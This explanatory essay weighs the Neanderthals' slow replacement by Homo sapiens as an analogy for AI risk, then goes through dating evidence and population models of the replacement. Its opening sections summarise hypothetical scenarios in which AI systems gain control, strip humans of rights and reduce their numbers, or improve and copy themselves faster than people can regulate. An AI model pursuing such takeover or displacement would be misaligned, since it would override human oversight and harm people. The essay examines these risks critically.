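# The slow replacement of the Neanderthals and the fast rise of AI: what the difference in speed changes

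## What is being compared, and why might speed matter?

Neanderthals were humans who lived across Europe and western Asia, from the Iberian Peninsula to the Altai Mountains in Siberia, until about 40,000 years ago. They were hominins, the group that includes humans and all their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. The Denisovans were an eastern sister group, known mostly from DNA. Geneticists first identified one in 2010, from a girl's finger bone found in Denisova Cave in the Altai, and the youngest known Denisovan remains are between 48,000 and 32,000 years old. *Homo sapiens*, the species of everyone alive today, arose in Africa and spread into Eurasia between roughly 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. The Neanderthals and Denisovans had disappeared by the end of that spread or not long after.

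The date of the common ancestor is less settled. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026) puts the split between the Neanderthal and modern human lines at 520,000 to 630,000 years ago, while *Hypothesis*, a March 2026 article on Neanderthal origins, puts it at 694,000 to 825,000. Researchers agree that the populations interbred when they met again. People of non-African descent carry about 2% Neanderthal ancestry on average, with individuals ranging from 1 to 4%, according to Tsoupas and colleagues. Early modern humans from Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia had more, about 2.9%, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, and the share may have reached 6 to 10% in the first few generations after the mixing, before natural selection removed much of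 it.

A little Neanderthal DNA survives in the genomes of people living today. The usual word for what happened to the Neanderthals is "replacement". It means that one population takes over another's range, with or without killing, until the other no longer exists as a separate population.

### The argument from the Neanderthals to AI

Writers on AI risk cite this history as a warning. In its basic form the argument is short:

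1. A more capable newcomer, *Homo sapiens*, displaced its closest relatives.
2. AI may become more capable than humans.
3. So AI may displace humans.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey for a wide audience, makes the comparison in more or less this form. It attributes human power over other species to intelligence, and names woolly mammoths and Neanderthals among the species that humans helped drive to extinction. It adds that much of the harm was not deliberate, since people were only putting their own goals first. AI systems that controlled the environment better than humans do could then treat humans the way someone treats an ant colony when clearing it off the front lawn, without malice. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human AI, Aguirre (2025) writes "Ask the neanderthals how that goes" about the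 prospect of dangerously powerful digital intelligences replacing humans. Aguirre thinks this replacement is more than plausible and expects such intelligences "in years, not decades".

The hominin argument is appealing partly because it assumes little about the inside of an AI system. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the more usual case for catastrophe as a series of premises, beginning with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. People who doubt that premise can reject that case. The hominin argument doesn't rely on it, because the Neanderthals disappeared even though, as far as anyone knows, *Homo sapiens* had no plan to replace them.

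The weakest part of premise 1 is the phrase "more capable". Neanderthals had Europe to themselves for some 350,000 years, and archaeologists disagree about whether the people who came after them were any cleverer. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018) contrasts two kinds of explanation. On a fitness explanation, *Homo sapiens* had some advantage in survival or reproduction. On a drift explanation, the two populations were evenly matched and chance determined which one survived. Archaeology may not be able to decide between them, because a small advantage could matter over many generations and still leave no visible trace in the ground. If the drift explanation is right, premise 1 fails. The Neanderthal case would still show that a population can vanish without meeting a more capable one, but that is a different warning and has little to do with how clever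 AI becomes.

Much also depends on how strongly the conclusion is stated. In July 2024, in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett argued that AIs would have no obvious reason to take over the world by force: war consumes resources, the other side fights back, the attempt may fail, and trade usually brings more benefit. Erich Grunewald answered that all of this applied to *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals too, and the Neanderthals still died out, though Grunewald called the analogy imperfect and only one reason among several. Barnett accepted that when two populations live side by side, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out, but did not think the Neanderthal case could establish the stronger claim that it dies out by default unless the more intelligent population happens to share its values.

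Barnett seems right about the logic, since one history can show that an outcome is possible but not how often to expect it. The Denisovans add less evidence than an independent case would, because they met the same newcomer, modern humans, in roughly the same period. Still, the conclusion uses the word "may", which requires only that the outcome be possible, and Barnett agreed that AI is risky.

### Displacement from what?

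"Displacement by AI" can mean several kinds of loss. People may lose their work because companies can get the same labour from machines for less. They may lose their influence as AI systems take over decisions in firms, armies and governments. They may also lose their lives, and in the worst case humans could go extinct.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe all of these. On work, they expect competition to force companies to automate, much as a clothing company with manual looms cannot keep up with a rival that has industrial ones. On influence, they describe a slide into dependence. The unemployed may be comfortable enough, but humans have handed over so many functions, mostly out of convenience, that they no longer understand or control their own civilization. They bring up the Neanderthals when they discuss extinction. Yet the same pages end with humans as a "displaced, second-class species",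 which would still exist, unlike the Neanderthals. Aguirre similarly moves within a few sentences from machines that take over what people do, to machines that take over as architects of civilization, to the Neanderthals, who lost everything.

These losses need not happen together. In the 2024 thread, Barnett imagined AIs that gain almost all the world's wealth through lawful competition without harming anyone, and he thought this outcome would not be very bad in itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt was more worried that AI systems that had gained control peacefully might conclude that humans use too many resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means, and then reduce their numbers until a small population lived in something like a nature reserve. In this scenario the loss of influence is a step toward the loss of survival, whereas Barnett's scenario ends with the loss of influence.

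The hominin case bears directly only on survival. It is hard to identify a Neanderthal equivalent of employment or political influence, except perhaps access to game and shelter. A claim that AI will lead to redundancies in call centres, for example, would need a separate argument.

### Two speeds

The replacement of the Neanderthals took millennia, and AI changes within years. Put like that, it sounds as if the same process were running at two speeds. But the millennia are the time that one population needed to take the place of another, and the years are the time in which the newcomer's abilities change. Those are separate quantities, and each case has both:

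| | *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals | AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the newcomer takes the other's place | Several millennia of coexistence before the Neanderthals disappeared | Unknown, and probably different for work, influence and survival |
| How fast the newcomer's abilities change | Usually taken as roughly zero over the period | Large changes within a few years |

The familiar contrast is between the top left and bottom right cells. A like-for-like comparison would have to use one of the other two, and least is known about those. The "roughly zero" is more a working assumption than a finding. For instance, Tsoupas and colleagues use simulations to estimate population sizes and rates of mixing between groups, but none of these quantities represents improvement in people's abilities.

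How fast a newcomer improves does not determine how fast it replaces others, or the reverse. Rats that reach an island can wipe out its ground-nesting birds without becoming any more capable. The chess program AlphaZero, by contrast, improved quickly without replacing human players. It started with only the rules and played against itself, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) recounts that after two hours it was beating typical human players. People still play chess, and some make a living at it.

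With AI, each of the two speeds may well increase the other, which is one reason they are easy to confuse. Hendrycks and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a new species of humans who do not die of old age, get 30% faster at thinking and acting every year, and can create adult offspring instantly for a few thousand dollars. The 30% is a change in ability, which over 25 years compounds to a factor of about 700 (1.3 to the power of 25). The cheap offspring provide population growth, which would let the new species spread quickly even if its members never got faster. The thought experiment is persuasive partly because it combines the two, but the *Homo sapiens* who walked into Europe had nothing like either.

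Twenty-five years is also a reasonable length for a human generation, meaning the average age of parents when a child is born. *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity* places the main episode of interbreeding 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, or about 2,000 generations back, which implies 20 to 25 years per generation. At 25 years, a thousand years is 40 generations, and a replacement that took several thousand years lasted well over 100 generations.

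An AI generation has no natural length of this kind. It could be one round of copying a system, retraining it, or replacing it with a successor, and these take very different amounts of time. Hendrycks, who has in mind AIs that alter and copy their own code, thinks several generations could fit into a few minutes. He also says that natural selection depends on the number of generations, not the absolute time. If so, a process that seems extremely fast in calendar time might take an ordinary number of AI generations, though humans would still experience it in calendar time.

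### Three claims about the difference

What follows from the difference in speed? There are at least three answers, and they sound like rivals.

- It makes the comparison irrelevant. A change that took foragers more than a hundred generations can teach nothing about software that changes several times within one. The remark about counting generations is one possible reply, and it helps only if AI systems really do evolve by something like natural selection.
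- It makes displacement by AI more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could progress faster than people can manage or regulate it. They imagine an AI that can do world-class AI research, copied 10,000 times and running at 100 times human pace, and suggest that decades of progress might then fit into a few months. Whatever else the Neanderthals lacked, they had time.
- It makes displacement easier to notice and resist. A change within one lifetime happens to people who remember what things were like before. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* offers a related reassurance, that any path to extinction by rogue AI passes a number of checkpoints which would serve as red flags. That depends on there being distinct steps, though, and speed might as easily blur them together.

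Each of these answers a different question. Whether the comparison is irrelevant depends on how far the fate of the Neanderthals should change anyone's estimate of what AI will do. Whether speed adds to the danger is a question about AI alone, and answering it means comparing a fast displacement with a slow one, which doesn't require any knowledge of the Neanderthals. The question about noticing concerns what people living through the change can see and what they can then do about it.

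All three claims can therefore be true together. For example, coastal erosion and flash floods both destroy houses, but a century of erosion records would be little help in predicting a flood. A flood is also more likely to kill the people indoors, and its arrival is obvious.

The pair that looks most contradictory is "more dangerous" and "easier to notice", and some arithmetic shows how they fit. Suppose that displacement goes ahead unless people notice it and then stop it, so that

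chance of averting it = chance of noticing × chance of stopping it once noticed.

In an invented example, people have a 30% chance of noticing a slow process and, if they notice it, a 90% chance of stopping it, so their overall chance of stopping it is 27%. With a fast process, they have an 80% chance of noticing but only a 20% chance of then stopping it, because so little time remains. Their overall chance falls to 16%. The fast process is more likely to succeed even though it is much easier to notice.

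If speed made people more likely to notice displacement and more likely to stop it once they noticed, it could not make displacement more likely, although it might still make it worse for those who lived through it. The word "resist" therefore covers both willingness and ability. Speed might make people more willing to resist, because they can see what they are losing, but leave them too few years to do it.

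## How long did Homo sapiens take to replace the Neanderthals?

Homo sapiens took anywhere from about a year to more than ten thousand years to replace the Neanderthals, depending on the size of the area. Homo sapiens could replace Neanderthals in a single cave from one season to the next, but replacing them across Europe took millennia.

Most published figures measure overlap, the time during which both populations lived in the same area, whether or not they met. This is not exactly the time the replacement took, because overlap starts with the first *Homo sapiens* to arrive, even if that group soon died out and only Neanderthals lived there for thousands of years afterward.

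### Europe

The usual estimate of the overlap in Europe dates from 2014. A team led by Thomas Higham spent six years dating 196 samples of bone, charcoal and shell from 40 sites between Russia and Spain, according to the Natural History Museum in London. They found that the Mousterian, the stone-tool tradition that archaeologists associate with Neanderthals, ended between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago, and earlier in some places than in others. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Neanderthals and modern humans ‘overlapped’ in Europe for up to 5,400 years* (2014), gives an overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years. The upper figure is slightly longer than written history. At 25 years to a generation, the range is 104 to 216 generations.

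The estimated end date has hardly changed since. *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo*, a June 2025 study of two Italian cave sites, still places the Neanderthals' disappearance at around 40,000 years ago. Iberia is the most likely exception, but specialists still disagree about it.

The estimated start date has changed considerably. At Ranis in Germany, Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues identified 13 pieces of human bone and tested 11 for DNA (*Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago*, 2024). All 11 came from *Homo sapiens*, and the layers date to between 47,500 and 43,260 years ago. Four *Homo sapiens* fossils from Bacho Kiro, a cave in Bulgaria, are roughly 45,900 to 42,600 years old, according to dates listed in *Back to the future* (Talamo, Kromer and colleagues, 2023). *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* therefore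 gives an overlap with Neanderthals of at least 5,000 years, or 200 generations. If the oldest possible date for Ranis is right, the overlap was closer to 7,500 years, or 300 generations.

A single tooth from Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in southern France, may push the first arrival of Homo sapiens back to about 54,000 years ago. That would make the overlap about 14,000 years, or 560 generations (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022, *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*).

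But 14,000 years is a poor estimate of how long the replacement took. Djakovic and colleagues describe the early arrivals as small and possibly unsuccessful migrations. The people of Bacho Kiro left no visible genetic trace in present-day Europeans, and after the first episode at Mandrin there is no sign of *Homo sapiens* in France for about another 12,000 years. Lasting settlement seems to have begun about 42,000 years ago. If we count from then, the replacement took around 2,000 years, or 80 generations. But this counts only the migration that succeeded, and nobody alive 45,000 years ago could have known which one that would be.

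### Why the dates are uncertain

Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and stop when they die. Half of what remains decays about every 5,570 years. After 50,000 years, which is about nine of these half-lives, 0.2% is left, close to the least a laboratory can measure.

So little carbon-14 remains in a 50,000-year-old bone that a trace of newer carbon can badly distort its date. If 1% of the bone's carbon is modern, from soil or a conservator's glue, the bone will contain about six times as much carbon-14 as it should and appear more than 14,000 years too young. Higham's team filtered the collagen they extracted from bone to remove such contamination. They could not confirm the late dates that had made southern Spain and Gibraltar look like the Neanderthals' last refuge.

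The amount of carbon-14 in the air has also varied, so researchers have to convert raw ages into calendar years using material whose age they know independently. Tree rings work very well for this, but the unbroken series goes back only 14,200 years. Beyond that, researchers depend on cave formations and on lake and sea sediments. For dates around 42,000 years ago, according to Talamo and colleagues, the conversion curve has one measurement every 120 to 250 years, each with an error of 250 to 350 years.

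Radiocarbon dating is least accurate for the period when the replacement happened. Djakovic and colleagues explain that the radiocarbon clock ran almost twice as fast as it should have between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, because carbon-14 production rose sharply as the Earth's magnetic field weakened. This makes the period look longer than it was. Researchers corrected for this only in 2020, so the 2014 figure of 2,600 to 5,400 years may be somewhat too long.

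Imprecise dates can also make two populations that followed one another look as if they lived side by side. This can easily happen when the uncertainty is as large as it is for one Neanderthal bone from Fond-de-Forêt in Belgium, which could be anywhere from 44,860 to 42,070 years old. Talamo and colleagues think that most dates from the period are too coarse to settle who was where and when.

### France and northern Spain

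For one region, Djakovic and colleagues estimate an overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years, or 56 to 116 generations. They used 66 radiocarbon dates from 18 sites. Their starting point is that nobody ever digs up the first or the last member of a population, so the true arrival came before the oldest find and the true end came after the youngest. To estimate the missing time they used optimal linear estimation, a method that conservation scientists use to judge when a rarely seen species died out. It works like this:

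1. Take the youngest dates for the population, ideally about ten, each from a separate layer.
2. Look at the gaps between them. If the finds are close together and then stop, the population probably ended soon after the last one. If they thin out gradually, it probably lasted a good while longer.
3. Fit a standard curve, the Weibull distribution, to the spacing. The fit gives each date a weight, and the estimated end is the weighted sum a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + … + aₖTₖ, where the T's are the dates and the weights add up to 1. Some weights are negative, which allows the estimate to fall after the youngest find. An ordinary average never could.
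4. For an arrival, take the oldest dates and run the calculation backwards in time.
5. Since every radiocarbon date is really a range, pick a date at random from within each range, repeat the whole calculation 10,000 times and average the results.

The estimated arrival date of *Homo sapiens* is 42,650 to 42,270 years ago, based on the Protoaurignacian, a tradition of small stone blades that most archaeologists attribute to *Homo sapiens*. There are two estimates for when the Neanderthals disappeared. Neanderthal bones suggest 40,870 to 40,460 years ago, which gives an overlap of 1,400 to 2,200 years. The Châtelperronian, a tool tradition usually attributed to late Neanderthals, ended nearer 39,800 years ago, which gives an overlap of 2,400 to 2,900 years. The familiar range of 1,400 to 2,900 years combines the two.

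These are central estimates with wide margins. The overlap could reach about 5,400 years, but only if Homo sapiens arrived at the earliest date and the last Neanderthals lived until the latest date that the method's 5% limits allow.

Researchers also dispute who made the tools. The evidence that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian tools comes from remains at two French sites, Grotte du Renne and Saint-Césaire. *Anatomically modern human in the Châtelperronian hominin collection*, a 2023 study of bones from Grotte du Renne, describes how a reassessment of Saint-Césaire broke the link between the skeleton there and the Châtelperronian tools. If *Homo sapiens* made these tools, they were in France by about 45,000 years ago and overlapped with the last dated Neanderthals for roughly 3,400 to 4,900 years. The evidence that *Homo sapiens* made the Protoaurignacian tools is also thin, since it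 depends on two milk teeth from Italy.

Even within this region, the two populations may have kept apart. The oldest Protoaurignacian sites cluster around the Pyrenees and the Mediterranean coast, at a time when Châtelperronian sites persisted further north.

Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023), in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, extended the comparison to 16 regions, using a collection of 1,544 dates. They ran the analysis once with a wider set of dates and once with only those from material that people had clearly handled, such as cut-marked bone or charcoal from a hearth. The table, calculated for this report from their results, shows the time between the most likely dates for the first *Homo sapiens* tools and the last Neanderthal tools.

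| Region | Wider set of dates | Stricter set | In generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Danube | 7,900 years' overlap | 6,100 years' overlap | 246 to 318 |
| Aquitaine (south-west France) | 4,800 years' overlap | 2,300 years' overlap | 91 to 191 |
| Cantabria (northern Spain) | 2,900 years' overlap | 2,200 years' overlap | 88 to 116 |
| Carpathians | None; 2,400 years empty | None; 3,800 years empty | – |
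| Britain | None; 1,200 years empty | None; 7,200 years empty | – |

The timing varied more by region than one would guess from the continental figure. In a quarter of the regions, including the northern Meseta just south of Cantabria, Neanderthals had gone before *Homo sapiens* arrived, so "replacement" there means moving into empty land. On the Mediterranean side of Iberia, Neanderthal tools last until about 36,700 years ago, long after the date usually given for the Neanderthals' disappearance.

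The individual numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern. In Aquitaine, using a different set of dates is enough to halve the estimated overlap. For the lower Danube, Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues give only a minimum of 4,800 years. In Cantabria, the error ranges are so wide that the Neanderthals might have left before Homo sapiens arrived. Even where the overlap lasted 2,000 years, the two populations may not have been neighbours for all of it, because both occupied most regions only on and off.

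### One rock shelter

Grotte Mandrin, above the Rhône, allows a much finer measurement. Whenever people lit a fire there, soot settled on the walls, and within a few months a thin film of calcite covered it. Flakes of the wall later fell into the layers of debris on the floor. Vandevelde, Brochier and colleagues (2017), in *Establishment of occupation chronicles in Grotte Mandrin using sooted concretions*, polished sections of these flakes and drew the soot lines on each as a barcode. By matching the barcodes, much as specialists match tree rings, they could count visits and estimate the time between them.

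They looked closely at two changes of occupant. In the earlier one, makers of very small, standardised stone points followed makers of Mousterian tools. In the later one, Protoaurignacian groups followed the last Mousterian groups. Both times, the new group lit its first fire a few seasons to a few years after the previous group's last one.

Five years later, Slimak, Zanolli and colleagues (2022), in *Modern human incursion into Neanderthal territories 54,000 years ago at Mandrin, France*, identified a child's molar from the layer with the small points as *Homo sapiens*. They date the layer to between 56,800 and 51,700 years ago. All the identifiable teeth from the layers directly above and below belonged to Neanderthals. The newcomers stayed for about 40 years, according to *Neanderthals and humans agreed about one thing (2022)*, a news report on the find. Neanderthals then returned, and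 *Homo sapiens* did not permanently replace them until around 44,000 to 41,500 years ago.

Homo sapiens took about a year to replace the Neanderthals at this one shelter if we count a single change of occupant, or about 10,000 years (400 generations) if we count from their first arrival to their final takeover. The shelter probably stood empty for most of those 10,000 years.

Neanderthals appear to have remained elsewhere in the Rhône region after the final takeover of the Mandrin shelter. *Multi-method dating reveals 200 ka of Middle Palaeolithic occupation* describes them at the Maras rock shelter until as late as 39,280 years ago, which would be at least 2,000 years after they had lost Mandrin.

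The one-year gap is an uncertain estimate. Slimak and colleagues put it at "around a year", and *The three waves*, a 2023 paper on the same site, puts it at one year at most. But according to the 2017 study, nobody had yet proved that the calcite bands were annual, and in the worst case the method could resolve only decades. It is safer to say that each change of occupant took place within a lifetime, which would still be very quick by archaeological standards.

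The tooth is the more serious problem. Researchers have neither directly dated this single worn milk tooth nor obtained DNA from it. Slimak's team first tested horse teeth from the site, found poor preservation, and decided not to drill the human ones. Their identification therefore depends on the tooth's shape, especially the surface where enamel meets dentine. Shara Bailey, a specialist in fossil teeth quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, said the case was "not a slam dunk". Mylopotamitaki and colleagues also treat it as unconfirmed. If the child was a Neanderthal, one Neanderthal group followed another, and the 14,000-year overlap for Europe disappears. The later change of occupant would still stand, as far as the link between the Protoaurignacian and *Homo sapiens* can be trusted.

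### What DNA adds

Interbreeding also helps date contact. A child of mixed parentage inherits whole chromosomes of Neanderthal DNA. Recombination cuts these into shorter pieces in each later generation, so their average length shows roughly how many generations have passed. For example, a man from Peștera cu Oase in Romania had a Neanderthal ancestor four to six generations back, or 100 to 150 years before he lived.

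*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, a 2025 modelling study, cites two recent estimates, 50,500 to 43,500 and 49,000 to 45,000 years ago, for the mixing that left Neanderthal DNA in all non-Africans. These spans are 280 and 160 generations long, but a span may reflect uncertainty about the date rather than how long the mixing lasted. The narrower one comes from the Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes and refers to a single episode of mixing at some point within those 4,000 years. The wider one allows for contact that lasted millennia.

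Neither span measures how long the replacement took in Europe, because this mixing probably took place in south-western Asia. The longest estimate of contact came from Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum, who suggested in 2014 that the two populations might have interacted for up to 20,000 years, starting in Asia about 60,000 years ago. If contact began with the interbreeding, the newer dates shorten that to roughly 11,500 years, or 460 generations.

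*The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) describes a genetic study, published in July 2026, of 27 Neanderthals who lived in the Meuse Basin of Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. The researchers found almost no mating between close relatives, and one of them, Benjamin Peter, said that the population did not seem to be dying out. If that was true until near the end, the Neanderthals there may have declined only in the last part of a long overlap with *Homo sapiens*. But the 27 individuals are spread over 9,000 years, and there may be too few from the final centuries to tell.

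### Outside Europe

Nobody can give a comparable figure for the Denisovans. The age of their youngest known remains is uncertain by 16,000 years, or 640 generations, which is longer than any overlap proposed for Europe. Talamo and colleagues note that archaeologists still have no clear chronology for contact between Denisovans and *Homo sapiens*. Archaeologists know even less about *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*, two small-bodied species from islands in Indonesia and the Philippines, and have yet to show that either met *Homo sapiens*.

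## What set the pace of the replacement?

In the simplest model of a replacement, the two populations differ only in their growth rates. Suppose the newcomers multiply by a factor a in each generation and the residents by a factor b. The newcomers' growth advantage is s = ln a − ln b. The ratio of newcomers to residents changes by a factor of e^s each generation and e^(st) over t generations.

The time that newcomers need to go from 1% of the combined population to 99% follows from this:

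1. At 1%, the ratio of newcomers to residents is 1 to 99. At 99%, it is 99 to 1.
2. The ratio therefore has to grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801.
3. Since e^(st) = 9,801, t = ln(9,801)/s, or about 9.2/s generations.

The table applies this to people with 25-year generations. It supposes that each Neanderthal couple raises exactly two children who live to become parents.

| Advantage (s) | Surviving children per newcomer couple | Generations | Years |
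|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 919 | 23,000 |
| 0.02 | 2.04 | 460 | 11,500 |
| 0.05 | 2.10 | 184 | 4,600 |
| 0.10 | 2.21 | 92 | 2,300 |

An advantage (s) of 0.05 means one more surviving child for every ten couples. The replacement would then take 4,600 years, within the range of the European dates. The starting share affects the time much less. If the newcomers begin as one person in a thousand and the residents end as one in a thousand, the time rises only by half, to 13.8/s generations.

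The formula holds only if the two populations live mixed together, the advantage stays constant for hundreds of generations, and the residents never respond. If Neanderthals had instead learned from the newcomers, so that the newcomers' initial advantage of 0.05 halved every 50 generations, the newcomers' share of the population would have grown from 1% and levelled off at about 27%. Neanderthals could have survived without fully closing the gap, provided they started catching up early.

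### A border that moves

Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* did not live mixed together across Europe, so *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, by Daniel Shultz, Marcel Montrey and Thomas Shultz, puts them in a line, with 50 Neanderthal bands on one side of a border and 50 *Homo sapiens* bands on the other. In each cycle of the simulation, every band has a 1% chance of dying out and being replaced by a copy of a neighbouring band. Away from the border, both neighbours are of the same kind as the band that died, so the border stays where it is. At the border, the two kinds compete for the empty place, and the paper calls the probability that *Homo sapiens* win it their fitness. At a fitness of 0.5, *Homo sapiens* have no advantage and the border moves only by chance.

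Replacement took about 50,000 cycles with a fitness of 0.55 and about 250,000 by chance alone. The simulation's rules explain the difference. The border moves about once every 100 cycles and has 50 places to go. At 0.55, 55 of every 100 moves go forward and 45 go back, a net gain of 10, so the border needs 500 moves to cover 50 places. Without an advantage, it is equally likely to move either way, and such a random walk needs on average 50 × 50 = 2,500 moves to reach one end or the other.

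Distance slows replacement more when it happens by chance than when one group has an advantage. If the number of bands doubles, replacement by chance takes four times as long, while replacement with an advantage takes twice as long.

A border slows the replacement even when one group has an advantage. A fitness of 0.55 corresponds to an s of about 0.2 per band lifetime, which is 100 cycles. In a mixed population, the formula gives 46 band lifetimes for the whole replacement. The line of bands needs 500 band lifetimes because only two of the 100 bands, those at the border, are competing at any moment.

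Distance also matters in models where people spread gradually over a landscape. The newcomers advance as a front at a speed of 2√(sD), where s is their advantage and D measures how far from their birthplace people settle. The geneticist Ronald Fisher derived this result in 1937 for the spread of an advantageous gene. Suppose people typically settle 40 km from where they were born, which makes D about 400 square kilometres per generation. With an s of 0.05, the front moves about 9 km per generation and takes about 8,400 years to cover 3,000 km. Doubling s to 0.10 shortens this only to about 5,900 years, because the speed depends on the square root of s.

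Even a small advantage can make replacement very likely. Under the line model's rules, *Homo sapiens* replace Neanderthals in about 88% of runs with a fitness of 0.51, and in about 98% with 0.52. Nearly certain replacement therefore requires a much smaller advantage than fast replacement does.

### Was chance too slow?

Shultz and colleagues use these timings to argue that *Homo sapiens* had some advantage. To convert cycles into years, they assume that the real replacement took about 10,000 years. With a fitness of 0.55, a band then lasts about 20 years. Replacement by chance alone takes five times as many cycles, so fitting it into the same period means a band lasts only four years, which is too short to raise a child. If bands lasted 20 years, replacement by chance would take at least 50,000 years.

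This argument depends heavily on the number of bands, because the time that replacement takes by chance grows with the square of that number. With a line of 22 bands on each side instead of 50, and bands that last 20 years, replacement by chance would take roughly 10,000 years. The paper does not specify the size of a band, and it acknowledges that chance could still explain the replacement if the Neanderthal population was small enough.

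Two further arguments in the paper do not depend on timing. *Homo sapiens* replaced Neanderthals, Denisovans and archaic populations in Africa, and if each outcome were a coin toss, the chance of winning all three would be 1 in 8. This is weak evidence, because 1 in 8 is not very rare and the newcomer was the same in all three cases. The second argument is better. If the border between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had moved at random, Neanderthals should have advanced deep into *Homo sapiens* territory before they finally lost, but no one has found Neanderthal fossils or tools in Africa.

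Even if *Homo sapiens* had higher fitness, they may not have been cleverer. In biology, fitness means how often something reproduces itself relative to its competitors, whatever the reason. Shultz and colleagues count a change of climate that hurt only Neanderthals as a fitness difference, and they think Neanderthals could have lost even if their minds were equally or more sophisticated. The argument from the Neanderthals to AI works only if the newcomer was "more capable", which a fitness advantage doesn't establish.

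One estimate of the Neanderthals' disadvantage looks too large to explain how slow the replacement was. In a genetic simulation by Harris and Nielsen, which the paper cites, Neanderthals were 63% as fit as *Homo sapiens* under one assumption about harmful mutations and 39% as fit under another. Even at 63%, s is 0.46, and the replacement would take 20 generations, or 500 years, in a mixed population. If the estimate is right, something else must have slowed the process, most likely distance and infrequent contact.

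### Replacement by migration

Oren Kolodny, an evolutionary biologist then at Stanford University, originally wanted to calculate how large an advantage modern humans had over Neanderthals, according to Bangor Daily News' *Humans didn't outsmart the Neanderthals, we just outlasted them* (2017). To do that, he needed a null hypothesis, an account of what would have happened if modern humans had no advantage. In the resulting paper, Kolodny and Feldman's *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (2017), the model produced the replacement without one.

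Inverse's *Neanderthals Were Screwed From the Very Start, Say Scientists* describes a simulation in which small bands die out at random and each is replaced by a new band, with equal chances of being either species. Meanwhile, a trickle of *Homo sapiens* bands arrives from Africa. Neanderthals disappeared in the vast majority of runs, and within 12,000 years (480 generations) even when few migrants came.

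The trickle is enough because it lets one side recover from losing. Suppose two gamblers bet on fair coin tosses until one is broke, but one of them has a relative who keeps sending money. That gambler can go broke several times and return to the table, while the other is out the first time. *Homo sapiens* could likewise die out in Europe and come back, as some of the early groups may have done, but Neanderthals had no population elsewhere to send replacements.

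The model does require that one species eventually lose, on the ecological principle that two species cannot live off the same resources in the same place indefinitely. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) gives some support for applying that principle here. It combined dated archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* occupied similar niches.

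Shultz and colleagues object that one-way migration is an "undeclared" proxy for fitness. If *Homo sapiens* could move into Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals could not do the reverse, *Homo sapiens* must have been better at something. The researchers are nearly as suspicious of models in which *Homo sapiens* simply start out more numerous.

Kolodny claims less for the model than the objection suggests. Kolodny called the study suggestive, not conclusive, and said that the outcome would have been the same even without selection or climate change (reported in ZME Science, 2017). These remarks leave open whether *Homo sapiens* also had an advantage. One answer to the objection itself is that people could have come from a larger and more populous homeland without being individually better at anything, much as a large country can send more emigrants to a small one than it receives. Shultz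 and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but find it hard to believe that two equally fit populations would differ so much in size.

The objection seems stronger against the idea that nothing favoured *Homo sapiens* than against the more modest idea that they were favoured by where they came from and how many of them there were. Even those advantages might count as fitness under Shultz and colleagues' broad definition, in which case much of the dispute is about what "fitness" means.

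### Replacement by mixing

Neanderthals might also have disappeared by gradually merging into a larger population. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, describe small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities and having children there. They assume that neither kind of DNA helps or hinders its carriers. In the model, almost all the Neanderthal DNA disappears in 10,000 to 30,000 years, or 400 to 1,200 generations.

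A simplified calculation shows why the replacement takes so long. If immigrants make up a share m of a community in each generation, the Neanderthal share of its DNA falls to (1 − m)^t after t generations. With one immigrant per hundred people in each generation, the Neanderthal share takes 458 generations, or about 11,500 years, to fall to 1%. With one per 250, it takes nearly 29,000 years. At either rate, people in the community might never see more than a handful of newcomers in their lifetimes.

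The weak point of Amadei and colleagues' model is its assumption that the *Homo sapiens* population is infinite and can keep supplying immigrants without running short or changing. They justify this with estimates of a few thousand Neanderthals and ten or a hundred times as many *Homo sapiens*, though they note that some estimates of the *Homo sapiens* population are as low as 5,000. The timing is less of a problem. The lower end of the model's range matches the roughly 10,000 years of contact that, according to Shultz and colleagues, most of the evidence supports, though some estimates of the overlap in Europe are much shorter. The upper end, 30,000 years, would require the mixing to have begun much earlier, and Amadei and colleagues cite genetic evidence that *Homo sapiens* DNA entered Neanderthal populations 200,000 to 250,000 years ago.

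### Neanderthals already in decline

In all the models so far, the newcomers cause the replacement, whether by competing, migrating or mixing. But if Neanderthals were dying out anyway, their own decline set the pace. Amadei and colleagues summarize two studies of this possibility. Vaesen and colleagues argue that Neanderthal groups were so small and isolated that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and random swings in births and deaths could have driven them extinct even without *Homo sapiens*. Degioanni and colleagues suggest that a fall in women's fertility might have been the cause.

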